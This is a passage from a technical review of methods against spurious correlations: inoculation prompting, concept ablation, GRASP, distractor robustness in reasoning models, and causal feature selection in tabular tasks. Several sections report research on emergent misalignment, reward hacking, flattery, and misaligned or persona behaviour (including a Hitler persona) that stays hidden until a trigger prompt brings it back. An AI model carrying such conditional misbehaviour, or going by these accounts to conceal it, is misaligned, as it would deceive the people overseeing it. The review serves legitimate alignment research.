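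Wichers and colleagues tested the models on reviews with the opposite pattern, where those that mention ambiance have the lower ratings, and averaged the results over at least ten training runs. The best of six inoculation prompts recovered most of the accuracy that ordinary fine-tuning had lost to the shortcut. As a baseline, they left the training prompts unchanged and added a warning at test time that ratings range from 0 to 4 regardless of category. This warning made only a small difference, and even the worst inoculation prompt did substantially better.

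The instruction has to describe the right shortcut. Prompts that attributed the higher ratings to reviews about food, or about shoe size, worked much worse, so the benefit doesn't come simply from using different prompts in training and testing. In a second dataset, food was the misleading topic and the prompts did not list the topics, which made the shortcut less obvious. Inoculation again did better than all the baselines.

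Wichers and colleagues also looked for a way to choose an instruction without training a model with each candidate. They gave each instruction to the original Llama model and measured how much more accurate the model was on reviews with the training pattern than on reviews with the opposite pattern. A large difference means the instruction makes the model use the shortcut. Across all the instructions, this difference correlated at 0.90 with accuracy after inoculated training. Some of the instructions were neutral or irrelevant, so part of the correlation may reflect the gap between relevant and irrelevant instructions. In three other experiments, on reward hacking, flattery and toxic replies, the correlations were between 0.57 and 0.69.

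### Why asking for a behavior can prevent it

It seems odd that a model should learn less of a behavior when its training prompts ask for it. Wichers and colleagues explain this with a simple formula. Let T be the number of extra points a model gives a review for mentioning ambiance. Suppose that training moves T to the level that fits the data best, T\*, as long as the instruction is present, and that a fraction k of the change carries over to prompts without it. Then

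change in T without the instruction = k · (T\* − T₀)

where T₀ is the level that the instruction produces before training. With invented numbers, let T\* be 2.5 points and k be 0.9. If the instruction already makes the model add 2 points, training adds only 0.45 points to its ordinary behavior. If the instruction is about shoe size and adds nothing, training adds 2.25 points.

The formula also predicts that inoculation will fail when the instruction itself produces the behavior that the training is supposed to teach, because the model then learns less of that behavior too. In a test with GPT-4.1 mini, the training answers were both empathetic and playful. An instruction to be playful kept the model from learning playfulness, but also from learning empathy, since playful answers tend to be empathetic. When the training answers were playful and brief, an instruction to be brief left the playfulness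 almost intact.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), who developed the method independently and also called their paper *Inoculation Prompting*, describe the instruction as making the training answer less surprising, which leaves less pressure on the model to change. Suppose the correct rating is 4, and the model gives it a probability of 0.2 without the instruction and 0.8 with it. The cross-entropy loss falls from 1.61 to 0.22, and the gradient on that answer's score shrinks from 0.8 to 0.2. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) calls this "explaining away", because the instruction accounts for part of the answer's probability and leaves less for training to attribute to the unwanted concept. In the XOR example, a shortcut slowed the learning of the true feature in a similar way, by making the network confident too early, whereas inoculation uses this effect to slow the learning of the shortcut.

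An experiment with invented associations supports this account. Tan and colleagues trained a model to answer in capital letters when told that it was Alice and in Spanish when told that it was Bob. Prompts that relied on these associations worked as inoculations only after this training. The wording of the prompts had not changed, so their effect depended on the behavior they produced in the model.

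The mechanism isn't fully understood, however. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, fine-tuned a model on malicious answers and confirmed that inoculation prompts lower the loss on them. The prompts also weakened the part of the gradient that pushes the model toward malice. But inoculation still protected the model when the researchers removed that part altogether, so weakening it cannot be the whole explanation.

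### Behavior tied to the training prompt

Another explanation is that the model learns to show a behavior only when the training prompt is present. Riché and Warncke (2026) call this conditionalization in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*. They found that even an arbitrary prompt, repeated in every training example, can keep a learned behavior from appearing when the prompt is absent. Conditionalization can also suppress the behavior that the training was meant to teach. In the formula above, it corresponds to a low k.

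Conditionalization can't explain most of the benefit in the restaurant experiment, because the prompts about food and shoe size did badly. Grant and colleagues found the same with malicious answers. Training with random sentences or neutral instructions left 97 and 95 percent, respectively, of the malice that the model learned without protection. But when they also changed the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) between training and testing, most of the malice that remained after inoculation disappeared, so some of the behavior was tied to the training context.

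Riché and Warncke recommend rephrasing the instruction from one example to the next, which makes it harder for the model to tie everything it learns to one fixed text. But rephrasing can weaken the protection. In an experiment by Grant and colleagues, the model's flattery score was 94.1 out of 100 without inoculation, 41.1 when each example used one of three prompts, and 5.6 on average when all examples used the same prompt. In the malice experiment, a single fixed prompt gave nearly complete protection but also kept the model from learning to write in capital letters, a harmless habit the researchers had added to the training answers.

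### Removing the concept from the model's activations

Inoculation prompting supplies the unwanted concept during training. Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, instead makes the concept unavailable during training. As a language model processes a text, each layer produces lists of numbers called activations. A concept such as "this review mentions ambiance" often corresponds to a direction in the space of these lists. CAFT works as follows:

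1. Find candidate directions, either with principal component analysis or with a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into many separate features.
2. Label the directions that stand for the unwanted concept.
3. During fine-tuning, remove the part of every activation that lies along those directions.

For an activation h and a direction u of length 1, the last step replaces h with

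h − (h · u)u

If h is (3, 4) and u is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). The model then has to fit the training answers without the first number, and no gradient flows back through that direction. After fine-tuning, the model runs without this step.

Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) object in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* that this removes too much. For example, a compliment about a restaurant's ambiance is a legitimate sign of a good rating, but a model that cannot represent ambiance cannot use it. They argue that training should only be kept from increasing the model's reliance on the concept. Their method, GRASP, fine-tunes a model normally and finds the strongest single pattern in how each weight matrix changed. It then fine-tunes the original model again, subtracting that pattern from every gradient. Nobody has to name the shortcut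 in advance, but the method assumes that the shortcut changes the weights more, and more uniformly, than the task does.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues tested the methods on emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of harmful answer starts to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. The training data was computer code with hidden security flaws. They treat emergent misalignment as a spurious correlation with a common cause, because the dataset's creators had asked for code that a malicious programmer might write. Every example therefore fits both "write insecure code" and "be malicious", just as every restaurant review fits both rules for the rating. The intended task is to write insecure code, so a higher number in the last column of the table means that the model learned more of that task.

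| Method | Misaligned answers to general questions | Success at the task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| CAFT, principal components | 0.5% | 84.8% |
| CAFT, sparse autoencoder | 2.4% | 87.3% |
| GRASP | 0.0% | 92.3% |

CAFT's loss of task performance fits the objection that it removes useful information, but the results of a second experiment, on bad medical advice, do not. In that experiment, a version of CAFT that used GRASP's directions scored higher on the task than both GRASP and ordinary fine-tuning. It reduced misaligned answers from 2.7 to 1.3 percent, while GRASP reduced them to 0.5 percent.

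### Concepts with more than one direction

CAFT can also fail because a model may represent the same concept in several ways. When Gilligan-Lee and colleagues blocked a single labeled direction in the gradients, 0.6 percent of answers were misaligned after one pass through the data and 3.3 percent after two. They conclude that the model had begun to represent the trait along new directions.

Image models have a similar problem. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) compared projecting out one direction with training a classifier on examples in which the spurious concept was altered. On CelebA, projection scored 22.6 on the paper's measure of improvement, and training on altered examples scored 70.6. The paper attributes the difference to redundant directions that remain after the projection.

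Removing several directions doesn't always solve this. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) removed five directions from the middle layer of three small language models while fine-tuning them on documents with invented facts. This was meant to keep the models' activations on unrelated text from revealing what the documents were about. The traces of the documents weakened somewhat, but substantial ones remained in every model.

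*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared CAFT with inoculation prompting in nine experiments, each with one wanted and one unwanted trait. On average, inoculation prompting offered a better balance between keeping the wanted trait and suppressing the unwanted one, though the uncertainty was large. In three experiments, no prompt could reliably produce the unwanted trait. In one of these, the trait was a cipher that the model did not yet know, and in another it was hate speech that the model refused to write. Inoculation prompting was among the weakest methods in these three experiments, as the formula predicts when T₀ is close to zero, and CAFT was slightly better.

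Their own method replaces the prompt with an adapter, a small set of added weights. They train the adapter on examples of the unwanted trait, attach it with its weights fixed while the model learns the task, and then remove it. This worked in all three experiments because the model only has to be able to learn the trait, even if no prompt can produce it.

### Knowing the cue and finding the words

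Someone has to know the shortcut before writing an inoculation prompt or labeling a direction for CAFT. In *Alex Mallen's Shortform*, Mallen notes that the best prompts in his work with Wichers and colleagues were quite specific. One told the model to write code that works only on the provided test case. Writing such a prompt requires developers to know how the model will cheat.

Small changes in wording can also matter a lot. In the restaurant experiment, stating that reviews with the ambiance category have higher ratings worked better than telling the model to give them higher ratings. In the flattery experiment, users proposed correct solutions to mathematics problems, and the model learned to agree with them. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" was an effective inoculation, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on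 Sycophancy* tested inoculation on a rebuilt version of this task and found that the models rarely corrected a user's false claim. In that version, the model has to give the right answer as well as avoid agreeing with the user's wrong one.

### When the suppressed behavior returns

A model can keep a behavior it no longer shows under ordinary prompts. When Wichers and colleagues put the instruction about ambiance back into the test prompts, the inoculated model relied on the shortcut more than a model trained without the instruction did.

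Other prompts can have the same effect. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the inoculation prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant." The model then gave misaligned answers when told that it was a "maximally truth-seeking AI", although the original model did not when told the same thing. In another experiment, the training data included 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, and the inoculation prompt told the model to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. When asked its name without that prompt, the inoculated model almost never answered "Hitler", while a model trained without inoculation did so 31 percent of the time. With the prompt, the inoculated model answered "Hitler" nearly every time, and it often did so even when instructed never to adopt unexpected characters.

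A prompt's wording does not fully predict whether it will have this effect. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) inoculated models against five kinds of harmful advice. Their smaller model gave misaligned answers 1.2 percent of the time without a system prompt and 48.1 percent of the time with the inoculation prompt. For many other prompts, they compared the model's activations just before it answered with its average activations on the inoculated training examples. This similarity had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the rate of misaligned answers, compared with 0.67 for text similarity. When the suppressed behavior was writing in capital letters, the figures were 0.90 and −0.24. These correlations do not show that similar activations cause the behavior to return.

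Several groups have tried to close this gap. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on false answers it had written itself under the inoculation prompt. Similar and opposite prompts then no longer caused misaligned answers, but the inoculation prompt still did in 11.6 percent of cases, down from 21.6 percent when another model had written the training answers. The same change did not help Qwen3-32B. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026) replaced the prompt with an invented token, after first teaching the model to associate the token with permitted misbehavior. This worked no better than ordinary inoculation, and related prompts still brought the behavior back. *Sealing Conditional Misalignment in Inoculation Prompting* (Gautam and Shah, 2026) reports that consistency training, which teaches a model to answer alike under different prompts,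 reduces the problem with few drawbacks.

In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) use a small number of clean examples, which show the wanted behavior without the unwanted one. They give these examples varied ordinary prompts, repeat them until they make up a quarter of the training examples, and inoculate only the rest. With 5 percent clean examples, the unwanted behavior returned much less often than with standard inoculation, and the models kept more of the wanted behavior. Mislabeling flawed examples as clean made the unwanted behavior return more often. In the restaurant data, a clean example would be a review that praises the food without mentioning ambiance, or one that mentions ambiance and has a low rating. The dataset contains neither, so someone would have to collect or write some, which would also make reweighting possible.

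## Reasoning models given irrelevant material in the prompt

The mention of ambiance misled the restaurant model because such mentions had predicted high ratings in training. Text that predicted nothing in training can also mislead a language model. In one problem from GSM8K, a standard set of school mathematics problems, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats 3, bakes muffins with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each, so she earns (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 = $18 a day. Adding the sentence "Five of the eggs she sells are a little smaller than the others" doesn't change the answer, because every egg still sells for $2. But a solver might wrongly subtract those 5 eggs and get (16 − 3 − 4 − 5) × 2 = $8.

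In 2023 Shi and colleagues made a test called GSM-IC by inserting irrelevant sentences into GSM8K problems, and found that these sentences substantially reduced accuracy. In 2024 Mirzadeh and colleagues introduced GSM-NoOp, which adds clauses that sound relevant but aren't, and reported accuracy drops of up to 65 percent. They concluded that language models match patterns instead of reasoning.

Mirzadeh and colleagues did not release GSM-NoOp, so Qu and Gomes (2026) rebuilt it and added controls in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*. One control puts the same number into a neutral description, and another adds neutral text without a number. The table gives accuracy when the models wrote out their steps.

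| Added text | Llama-3.3-70B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 85.9% |
| Neutral, without a number | 94.1% | 85.6% |
| Neutral, with the number | 89.8% | 78.3% |
| Misleading clause | 78.0% | 55.6% |

Extra text alone barely lowered scores, and an unused number lowered them by a few points. Most of the drop came from clauses that suggest an operation.

Qu and Gomes also located the error inside Llama. They took problems that the model solved with the neutral clause but failed with the misleading one, and copied its activations from the neutral run into the misleading run. Copying at layer 22 of 80 or earlier fully restored the model's confidence in the right answer, but by layer 36 copying had almost no effect. Other experiments showed that the model selects which operations to perform between these layers and fills in the numbers from layer 40. The misleading clause therefore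 disrupts the choice of operations before any arithmetic takes place. This choice depends partly on attention heads, which carry information between positions in the text. Doubling the output of 134 heads that counteract the misleading clause fixed 51 percent of the failures, compared with 19 percent for random heads.

### Eleven tasks with three kinds of distractor

Outside school mathematics, irrelevant material usually comes from search results, tool outputs or earlier conversation. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) tested how such material affects seven reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. They used 2,766 questions from eleven datasets. Three require answers from retrieved documents, three test reasoning, three test alignment (including BBQ, a test of social bias), and two have the model use tools to serve customers of a shop and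 an airline.

Each question came in four versions: with no distractor, with random documents, with unrelated conversations between people and a chatbot, and with a "hard negative", a text that resembles the question but does not help answer it. The retrieval datasets already contained hard negatives. For other tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote them, and further checks removed any that changed the answer or gave it away.

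| Model | Average score, no distractor | Loss with random documents | Loss with random chats | Loss with hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.8 | 9.0% | 19.6% | 38.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.6 | 7.6% | 19.3% | 35.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.4 | 25.3% | 17.9% | 34.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | 15.1% | 23.8% | 30.3% |
| Qwen3-30B | 58.8 | 15.2% | 16.1% | 40.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 58.4 | 22.6% | 20.4% | 43.9% |
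| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32.4 | 64.2% | 29.2% | 80.6% |

The losses are relative to the score without distractors. The averages are harmonic means, which give the lowest scores the most influence, and this exaggerates the small Llama model's 80.6 percent loss with hard negatives. Much of that loss comes from the shop task, where the model's score fell from 10.2 to 0.8. With an ordinary average over the eleven datasets, the loss is 45 percent.

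The harm also varied widely between tasks. With hard negatives, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell only from 87.7 to 83.2 percent on competition mathematics, but from 84.0 to 33.0 percent on one of the retrieval datasets. On BBQ it fell from 94.0 to 60.5 percent. Lee and colleagues cite the BBQ result as evidence that even random text can cause misalignment, but in their table that result is listed under hard negatives. The BBQ scores were 90 percent with random documents and 84 percent with random chats.

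Larger Qwen3 models' scores generally fell less with distractors, but the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions were almost equally vulnerable. Giving models a search tool and a calculator raised their scores on questions without distractors but lowered them when distractors were present. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model takes a mistaken idea from a distractor into its plan and then repeats it at each later step.

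### Longer reasoning

Lee and colleagues grouped questions by how closely they resembled the distractor, the irrelevant material in the prompt. As the resemblance grew, the models wrote more reasoning but gave fewer correct answers. Longer distractors did not lead to longer reasoning, so the extra reasoning apparently came from examining text that looked useful, not just from having more text to process.

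The experiment varied the distractor and not the amount of reasoning, so it shows only that long reasoning and wrong answers occur together. A confusing distractor could cause both, in which case cutting the reasoning short might not help. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) reports that vision-language models with reasoning training mention irrelevant objects more often than the models they came from, especially in wrong answers. Once a model has mentioned an object, it may treat that object as evidence.

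### Training on inputs with distractors

Adding distractors to training questions while keeping the answers fixed is a form of augmentation, which teaches a model what to ignore. Lee and colleagues built a training set this way from other questions and compared several ways of using it with methods that need no training.

The simplest alternative was a prompt that helps the model find relevant passages in a long input. Another was context engineering, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the prompt or keeps notes on what has worked. Context engineering produced small gains, partly because the model that selects the context can also be distracted and sometimes discards information the task needs.

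For training, they tried supervised fine-tuning on given answers and reinforcement learning on the model's own solutions. The ordinary reward depends only on whether a judge model accepts the final answer. A model can earn it by recalling the answer from memory, even if it never found the relevant passage. The rationale-aware reward (RARE) adds a second condition:

1. The model copies or paraphrases the helpful information from the prompt into a marked part of its reasoning.
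2. A judge model compares this part with a reference passage.
3. The model receives an extra reward if the two match, and none otherwise.

The table gives the average scores with hard negatives.

| Method | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 6.3 | 41.6 |
| Prompting | 25.0 | 14.4 | 42.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 16.7 | 14.7 | 27.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, answer only | 31.5 | 23.4 | 42.3 |
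| Reinforcement learning with RARE | 33.4 | 25.6 | 44.4 |

Supervised fine-tuning made both Qwen models much worse, which Lee and colleagues attribute to the models forgetting earlier skills. Most of the improvement in the two smaller models came from ordinary reinforcement learning, and RARE added about 2 points to each. The largest gain they report for RARE, from 35.7 to 55.5 for Qwen3-4B with random documents, seems to be an error, because the eleven scores behind it have a harmonic mean of 44.7.

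During training with RARE, the share of reasoning that followed a distractor fell steadily. But Lee and colleagues state that the method also improves results on clean questions, so some of the gain may come from the model getting better at the tasks generally. RARE requires a reference passage for every training question, and a language model had to write many of these.

### Distractions that adapt to the solver

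A fixed set of distractors loses its effect once the model has learned to see through them. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Seirênes*, therefore have a model produce its own. For each mathematics problem:

1. The model attempts the problem eight times.
2. The same model, prompted as an adversary, writes two misleading hints.
3. The model attempts the problem eight more times with each hint.

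The solver earns a reward for each correct answer, with or without a hint. The adversary's reward for a hint is

share solved without the hint − share solved with it

If the model solves a problem in 7 of 8 attempts without the hint and 3 of 8 with it, the hint scores 0.5. If the model solves the problem only once in 8 attempts without the hint, no hint can score more than 0.125. The adversary therefore gains most from problems that the model can solve but gets wrong when misled. As the model improves, the adversary has to find new ways to mislead it.

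The main test used seven sets of hard math problems without hints. The table compares average accuracy before training, after the best standard reinforcement learning with the same budget, and after self-play.

| Model | Before | Standard | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.8% | 17.4% | 22.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 47.8% | 53.7% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | 56.7% | 60.1% | 63.9% |

The gains over the original models are 9.1, 10.2 and 7.2 points, and standard training alone achieves roughly half of each. Hints written before training helped less, even when the stronger Gemini 3 Flash wrote them. When Qwen3-4B wrote its hints in advance, they lowered its success rate by more than 5 points in 8.7 percent of training steps in the first half of training and 3.9 percent in the second. With the evolving adversary, this share rose from 18.4 to 20.4 percent.

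Unlike the sentence about small eggs, these hints are relevant to the problem. They typically begin with a valid step and then introduce a false one, so the model learns to check suggestions about the problem. This skill did not carry over to irrelevant sentences in school mathematics, where the measured loss was 2.96 before training and 3.05 after. On MMLU multiple-choice questions with added distractors, the loss fell from 9.39 to 4.91. The hints that the trained 4-billion-parameter model wrote also misled much stronger models, lowering average accuracy from 39.6 to 35.7 percent for GPT-5.1 and from 78.4 to 73.2 percent for Gemini 3 Flash.

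### Tests on newer models

Irrelevant text hurts recent models less than it hurt earlier ones, but it still lowers their performance. *Do Personalized LLMs Need the Whole Conversation?* (2026) compares answers based on a user's full conversation history with answers based only on the relevant evidence. On 180 questions, GPT-5.6-terra and Claude Opus 5.5 both did significantly better overall with the evidence alone. The exception was a group of questions in which the user had asked the model to forget something, where Claude Opus 5.5 scored 90.0 percent with the full history and 76.7 percent with the evidence alone.

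The effect of very long inputs is less certain. In *GraphNIAH* (2026), a test of reasoning about networks described in long texts, Gemini 3.8 Flash was right 71 percent of the time with 200,000 tokens of input and 60 percent with 922,000. GPT-5.6-Luna stayed between 38 and 44 percent. Neither change was statistically significant, and the type of distractor (essays, computer code or Wikipedia articles) made no clear difference.

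In logic puzzles, the content of distractors matters more than their length. *QMFOL* (2026) adds 20 irrelevant rules to each puzzle and reports small declines for Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 and larger declines for most other models. Adding 600 tokens of plain filler had little effect even on Qwen3-32B, the least robust model.

*The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (Islam, Ameen and Hamid, 2026) tested 16 models small enough to run on a home computer on puzzles with up to 128 irrelevant rules. Nine never fell below 95 percent accuracy. But the correct answer to all of these puzzles was "True", and the models without reasoning training nearly always failed a separate test with contradictory rules, usually by answering "True" again. Some of the high scores may therefore reflect a tendency to answer "True" rather than an ability to ignore the extra rules.

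None of these tests repeats the tasks of Lee and colleagues, so they do not show how much newer models would lose on those.

### Relevance and the training data

The model's mistake is to treat the sentence about small eggs as relevant, when the number five carries no information about Janet's income. Unlike a shortcut, the sentence need not correlate with the outcome in training, and the model may never have seen it before.

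Training problems may encourage this mistake. School problems seldom include a quantity the solution does not need, so the rule "use everything in the problem" fits most of the training data, just as "high if the review mentions ambiance" fitted all the restaurant reviews. A model could then learn to treat everything in a problem as relevant without learning a link between any particular feature and the answer.

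The most direct evidence for this explanation comes from changing the training data. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that irrelevant documents lowered a model's scores on factual questions by 30 to 40 percent, but by only 10 percent after training on questions with irrelevant context. This improvement does not prove the explanation, and the test itself encouraged the model to trust documents, because each prompt began with four solved examples whose documents contained the answer. Exposure to irrelevant text is also not always enough, since supervised fine-tuning on inputs with distractors failed in the experiments of Lee and colleagues.

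Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *MisleadQA*, tested more directly whether models misjudge relevance. They gave six open-weight models true passages that did not apply to the question, such as California's minimum wage in 2016 when the question asked about 2015. The models switched to the passage's answer on 29.3 percent of the questions they had answered correctly without a passage. When asked separately whether such passages applied, the models recognized only 62.4 percent as inapplicable. They still chose the wrong answer in 20.3 percent of the cases where they recognized the mismatch, so misjudged relevance explains only some of the errors.

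Irrelevant text can also interfere when it doesn't look like evidence. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) placed the sentence "Computers are useful" before "The capital of Germany is". This lowered the model's score for "Berlin" by 1.1, which cuts its odds against any word with an unchanged score to a third. In the five small models they studied, the attention heads that retrieve answers from the text gave little attention to the unrelated sentence. Other heads shifted some of their attention to it and contributed less to the correct answer. Blocking about ten of these other heads in each model from attending to the unrelated text restored 57 percent of the lost accuracy on average, without further training.

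## Sixteen tabular tasks on which causal features did not transfer better

A model loses no accuracy by ignoring the sentence about small eggs, because the sentence has no bearing on Janet's income. But the non-causal columns in a table about people often contain useful information. High blood pressure, for example, can result from diabetes, so it helps predict who has diabetes. Researchers who restrict a model to causes give up this information in the hope that its accuracy will hold up better in a new environment.

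Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested whether it does. They used 16 classification tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, each with a test environment that the models never saw in training. With the help of published research and a medical practitioner, they sorted the features of each task into overlapping sets:

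- The causal set contains features that almost certainly influence the outcome, where the reverse is hard to argue. For diabetes, these are sex, education, marital status and former smoking.
- The arguably causal set adds features that plausibly influence the outcome, even if the outcome may also influence them. Obesity can lead to diabetes, for example, but insulin treatment can also cause weight gain.
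- Anti-causal features are effects of the outcome, such as high blood pressure in the diabetes task.
- The full set also includes features with no clear causal link to the outcome.

| Task | Test environment | All features | Arguably causal | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | New England | 23 | 15 | 4 |
| Unemployment | People without a high school diploma | 26 | 21 | 11 |
| Voting | The South | 54 | 36 | 8 |
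| High blood pressure | Overweight or obese people | 18 | 14 | 5 |
| Death in hospital | Patients insured by Medicare | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |
| Correct answers in an online course | Other schools | 15 | 13 | 9 |

For each feature set, Nastl and Hardt trained 12 kinds of model, including boosted decision trees and neural networks. On the eight tasks with several training environments, they added 11 more, including IRM, Group DRO, DANN and CORAL. They tried 50 settings of each and chose among them by accuracy on held-out data from the training environments.

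### Results and robustness checks

On all 16 tasks, models using all the features had the highest accuracy in both the training and test environments, within the margin of error. Models using the arguably causal features came next, and those using only the causal features came last. On seven tasks, the models using only causal features did little more than predict the most common label. Accuracy fell significantly less between the training and test environments with all the features on seven tasks. It fell less with only the causal features on just one task, predicting death in hospital, where that model always predicted the most common label.

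Nastl and Hardt classed some features as effects in five tasks. Models that used only these effects sometimes did extremely badly in the new environment, but adding the effects to the causes improved accuracy there on all five tasks.

Methods that look for causes or invariances in the data brought no improvement. IRM, risk extrapolation and three related methods never beat standard models trained on the arguably causal features. Invariant causal prediction returned causes on only one of six tasks. PC, another causal discovery algorithm, returned causes on four of 14. For unemployment, PC selected the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year, which is more plausibly a result of unemployment than a cause.

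Because some of the sorting is debatable, Nastl and Hardt also removed causal features one at a time, added single features to the arguably causal set, and tried 500 random subsets per task. Only in the online course task did any subsets clearly beat the full set, and all of those subsets lacked the feature that records which skill a question tests. That skill is one of the clearest causes in the study, so this exception doesn't support selecting causal features either.

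The comparison is less even than the count of 16 suggests. For sepsis, 39 of the 40 features are arguably causal, so the two larger sets barely differ. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, reran the comparison on eight tabular datasets and report average accuracies, given here for the training environments and then for new ones:

| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All |
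|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 81.2% / 69.9% | 84.8% / 76.7% | 85.2% / 77.0% |
| Neural network | 80.5% / 69.7% | 81.9% / 73.8% | 83.6% / 73.3% |
| Group DRO | 80.9% / 69.6% | 83.8% / 73.5% | 78.4% / 72.3% |
| IRM | 67.9% / 61.2% | 68.2% / 63.0% | 71.2% / 64.9% |

Each row is an average over random settings, without tuning, so the rows are more useful for comparing features than for comparing methods. With XGBoost, 6.8 of the 7.1 points gained in new environments came from features that may well be causes. For the neural network and Group DRO, the remaining features slightly lowered accuracy in new environments. The evidence against using only the few features that are certainly causes is therefore much stronger than the evidence for adding features that are clearly not causes.

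### The Markov boundary

As long as the distribution stays the same, causes alone are not enough for the best predictions, because non-causal features can add information about the target. In the earlier example, adding the instrument reading X2 to the cause X1 lowered the squared error from 1 to 0.2. Now suppose the table also records the instrument's error M. M alone is useless for predicting Y, but X2 − M equals Y exactly, so the error falls to zero.

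An outcome's Markov boundary consists of its causes, its effects and the effects' other causes. Once a model has these features, no other feature in the table adds information about the outcome. Under standard assumptions, the boundary is the smallest set with this property, so leaving out any part of it raises the irreducible error. This result assumes that training and test data follow the same distribution, so it may not hold if the distribution shifts.

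The full table contains the boundary and is therefore just as informative. Any advantage of using the boundary alone must come from lower variance. Wan, Gorantla and colleagues (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Markov Boundary*, derive the size of this advantage for least squares on normally distributed data. With n training examples, p features that include the boundary, and irreducible error σ², the expected squared error is

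σ² + σ² · p/(n − p − 1)

For σ² = 1 and 1,000 examples, the error is 1.01 with a boundary of 10 features, 1.25 with a table of 200 features, and 2.00 with a table of 500.

Wan and colleagues then simulated 3,450 tasks with 40 to 1,000 features and trained six kinds of model, once on all the features and once on only the true boundary. Using only the boundary lowered the median error by 35 percent for ridge regression and 24 percent for a neural network. It lowered the error by 12 percent for TabPFN and 18 percent for TabICL, two transformers pretrained on millions of synthetic tables. The reduction was only 4 percent for XGBoost and 2 percent for the lasso, because both already select features as they train.

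In practice, someone has to find the boundary first. Wan and colleagues tried three discovery algorithms, none of which could handle more than 200 features within the computing budget, although the boundary helps most in larger tables. The features the algorithms selected rarely improved TabPFN. On tasks with 200 features, the best algorithm improved ridge regression in 98.9 percent of cases but TabPFN in only 37.4 percent.

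Omitting a boundary feature usually hurts accuracy more than including a redundant one, because more rows reduce the variance a redundant feature adds but cannot replace missing information. This fits the results of Nastl and Hardt, whose causal feature sets left out every effect and many possible causes. The simulations cover only numerical outcomes and no distribution shift, so they explain accuracy in the training environments better than in new ones.

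### Causes missing from the table

To explain the results in new environments, Reddy and colleagues argue that tables about people leave out important common causes, and that these causes differ between environments. For example, a state's economic policy may influence both household income and the use of food stamps.

A non-causal feature can make a model more stable across states. Suppose Y = X − 2U, where U is an unrecorded property of each state and X has mean U within each state. Within a state, raising X by 1 raises Y by 1. But in a state where U is higher by 1, the average X is higher by 1 and the average Y is lower by 1. If U varies enough between states, a regression of Y on X in the pooled data gives X a negative weight. If the data also include a column Z that closely tracks U without influencing Y, a regression on X and Z comes close to the rule X − 2Z, which also works in new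 states.

The mechanism is sound, but the evidence that it explains the benchmark results is weaker. Reddy and colleagues infer hidden common causes because several kinds of shift occur together, but this could also happen if the way the outcome arises differs between environments. They also estimate how much information the environment adds about the outcome once the features are known. Their estimates are about 2 for seven of the eight datasets, which makes them unreliable, because the true value cannot exceed 1 bit for a yes-or-no outcome.

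### The reply by Machlanski and colleagues

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, argue that the 16 tasks did not meet the conditions under which causal features should transfer better. They examined income, public health coverage and voting, three tasks with especially large performance gaps between the feature sets. Many of the features classed as causal, such as race and place of birth in the income task, were among those whose relation to the outcome changed most between environments, while many non-causal features had a nearly constant relation to it.

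They conclude that the features were misclassified or that causes were missing. The theory guarantees stability only for a model that includes all the causes of the outcome, and a survey rarely records them all. One feature's relation to the outcome can change even when the underlying mechanism does not. If health coverage depends on age and income by a fixed rule, and older people are richer in one state than in another, the relation between age alone and coverage will differ between the states.

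Machlanski and colleagues illustrate their argument with simulated data:

y = a·x + s·(b·r) + noise

Here x is the causal feature, r stands for the non-causal ones, and s is 1 in training. A regression on all the features had lower error than one on x alone when s was also 1 in the test data, and higher error when s was −1. If there is a single non-causal feature, a = b = 1, and x, r and the noise are independent with variance 1, the regression on all the features learns x + r. Its expected squared error is then 1 + (1 − s)², compared with 1 + s² for the regression on x alone.

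| s in the test data | All features | Causal feature only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| −1 | 5 | 2 |

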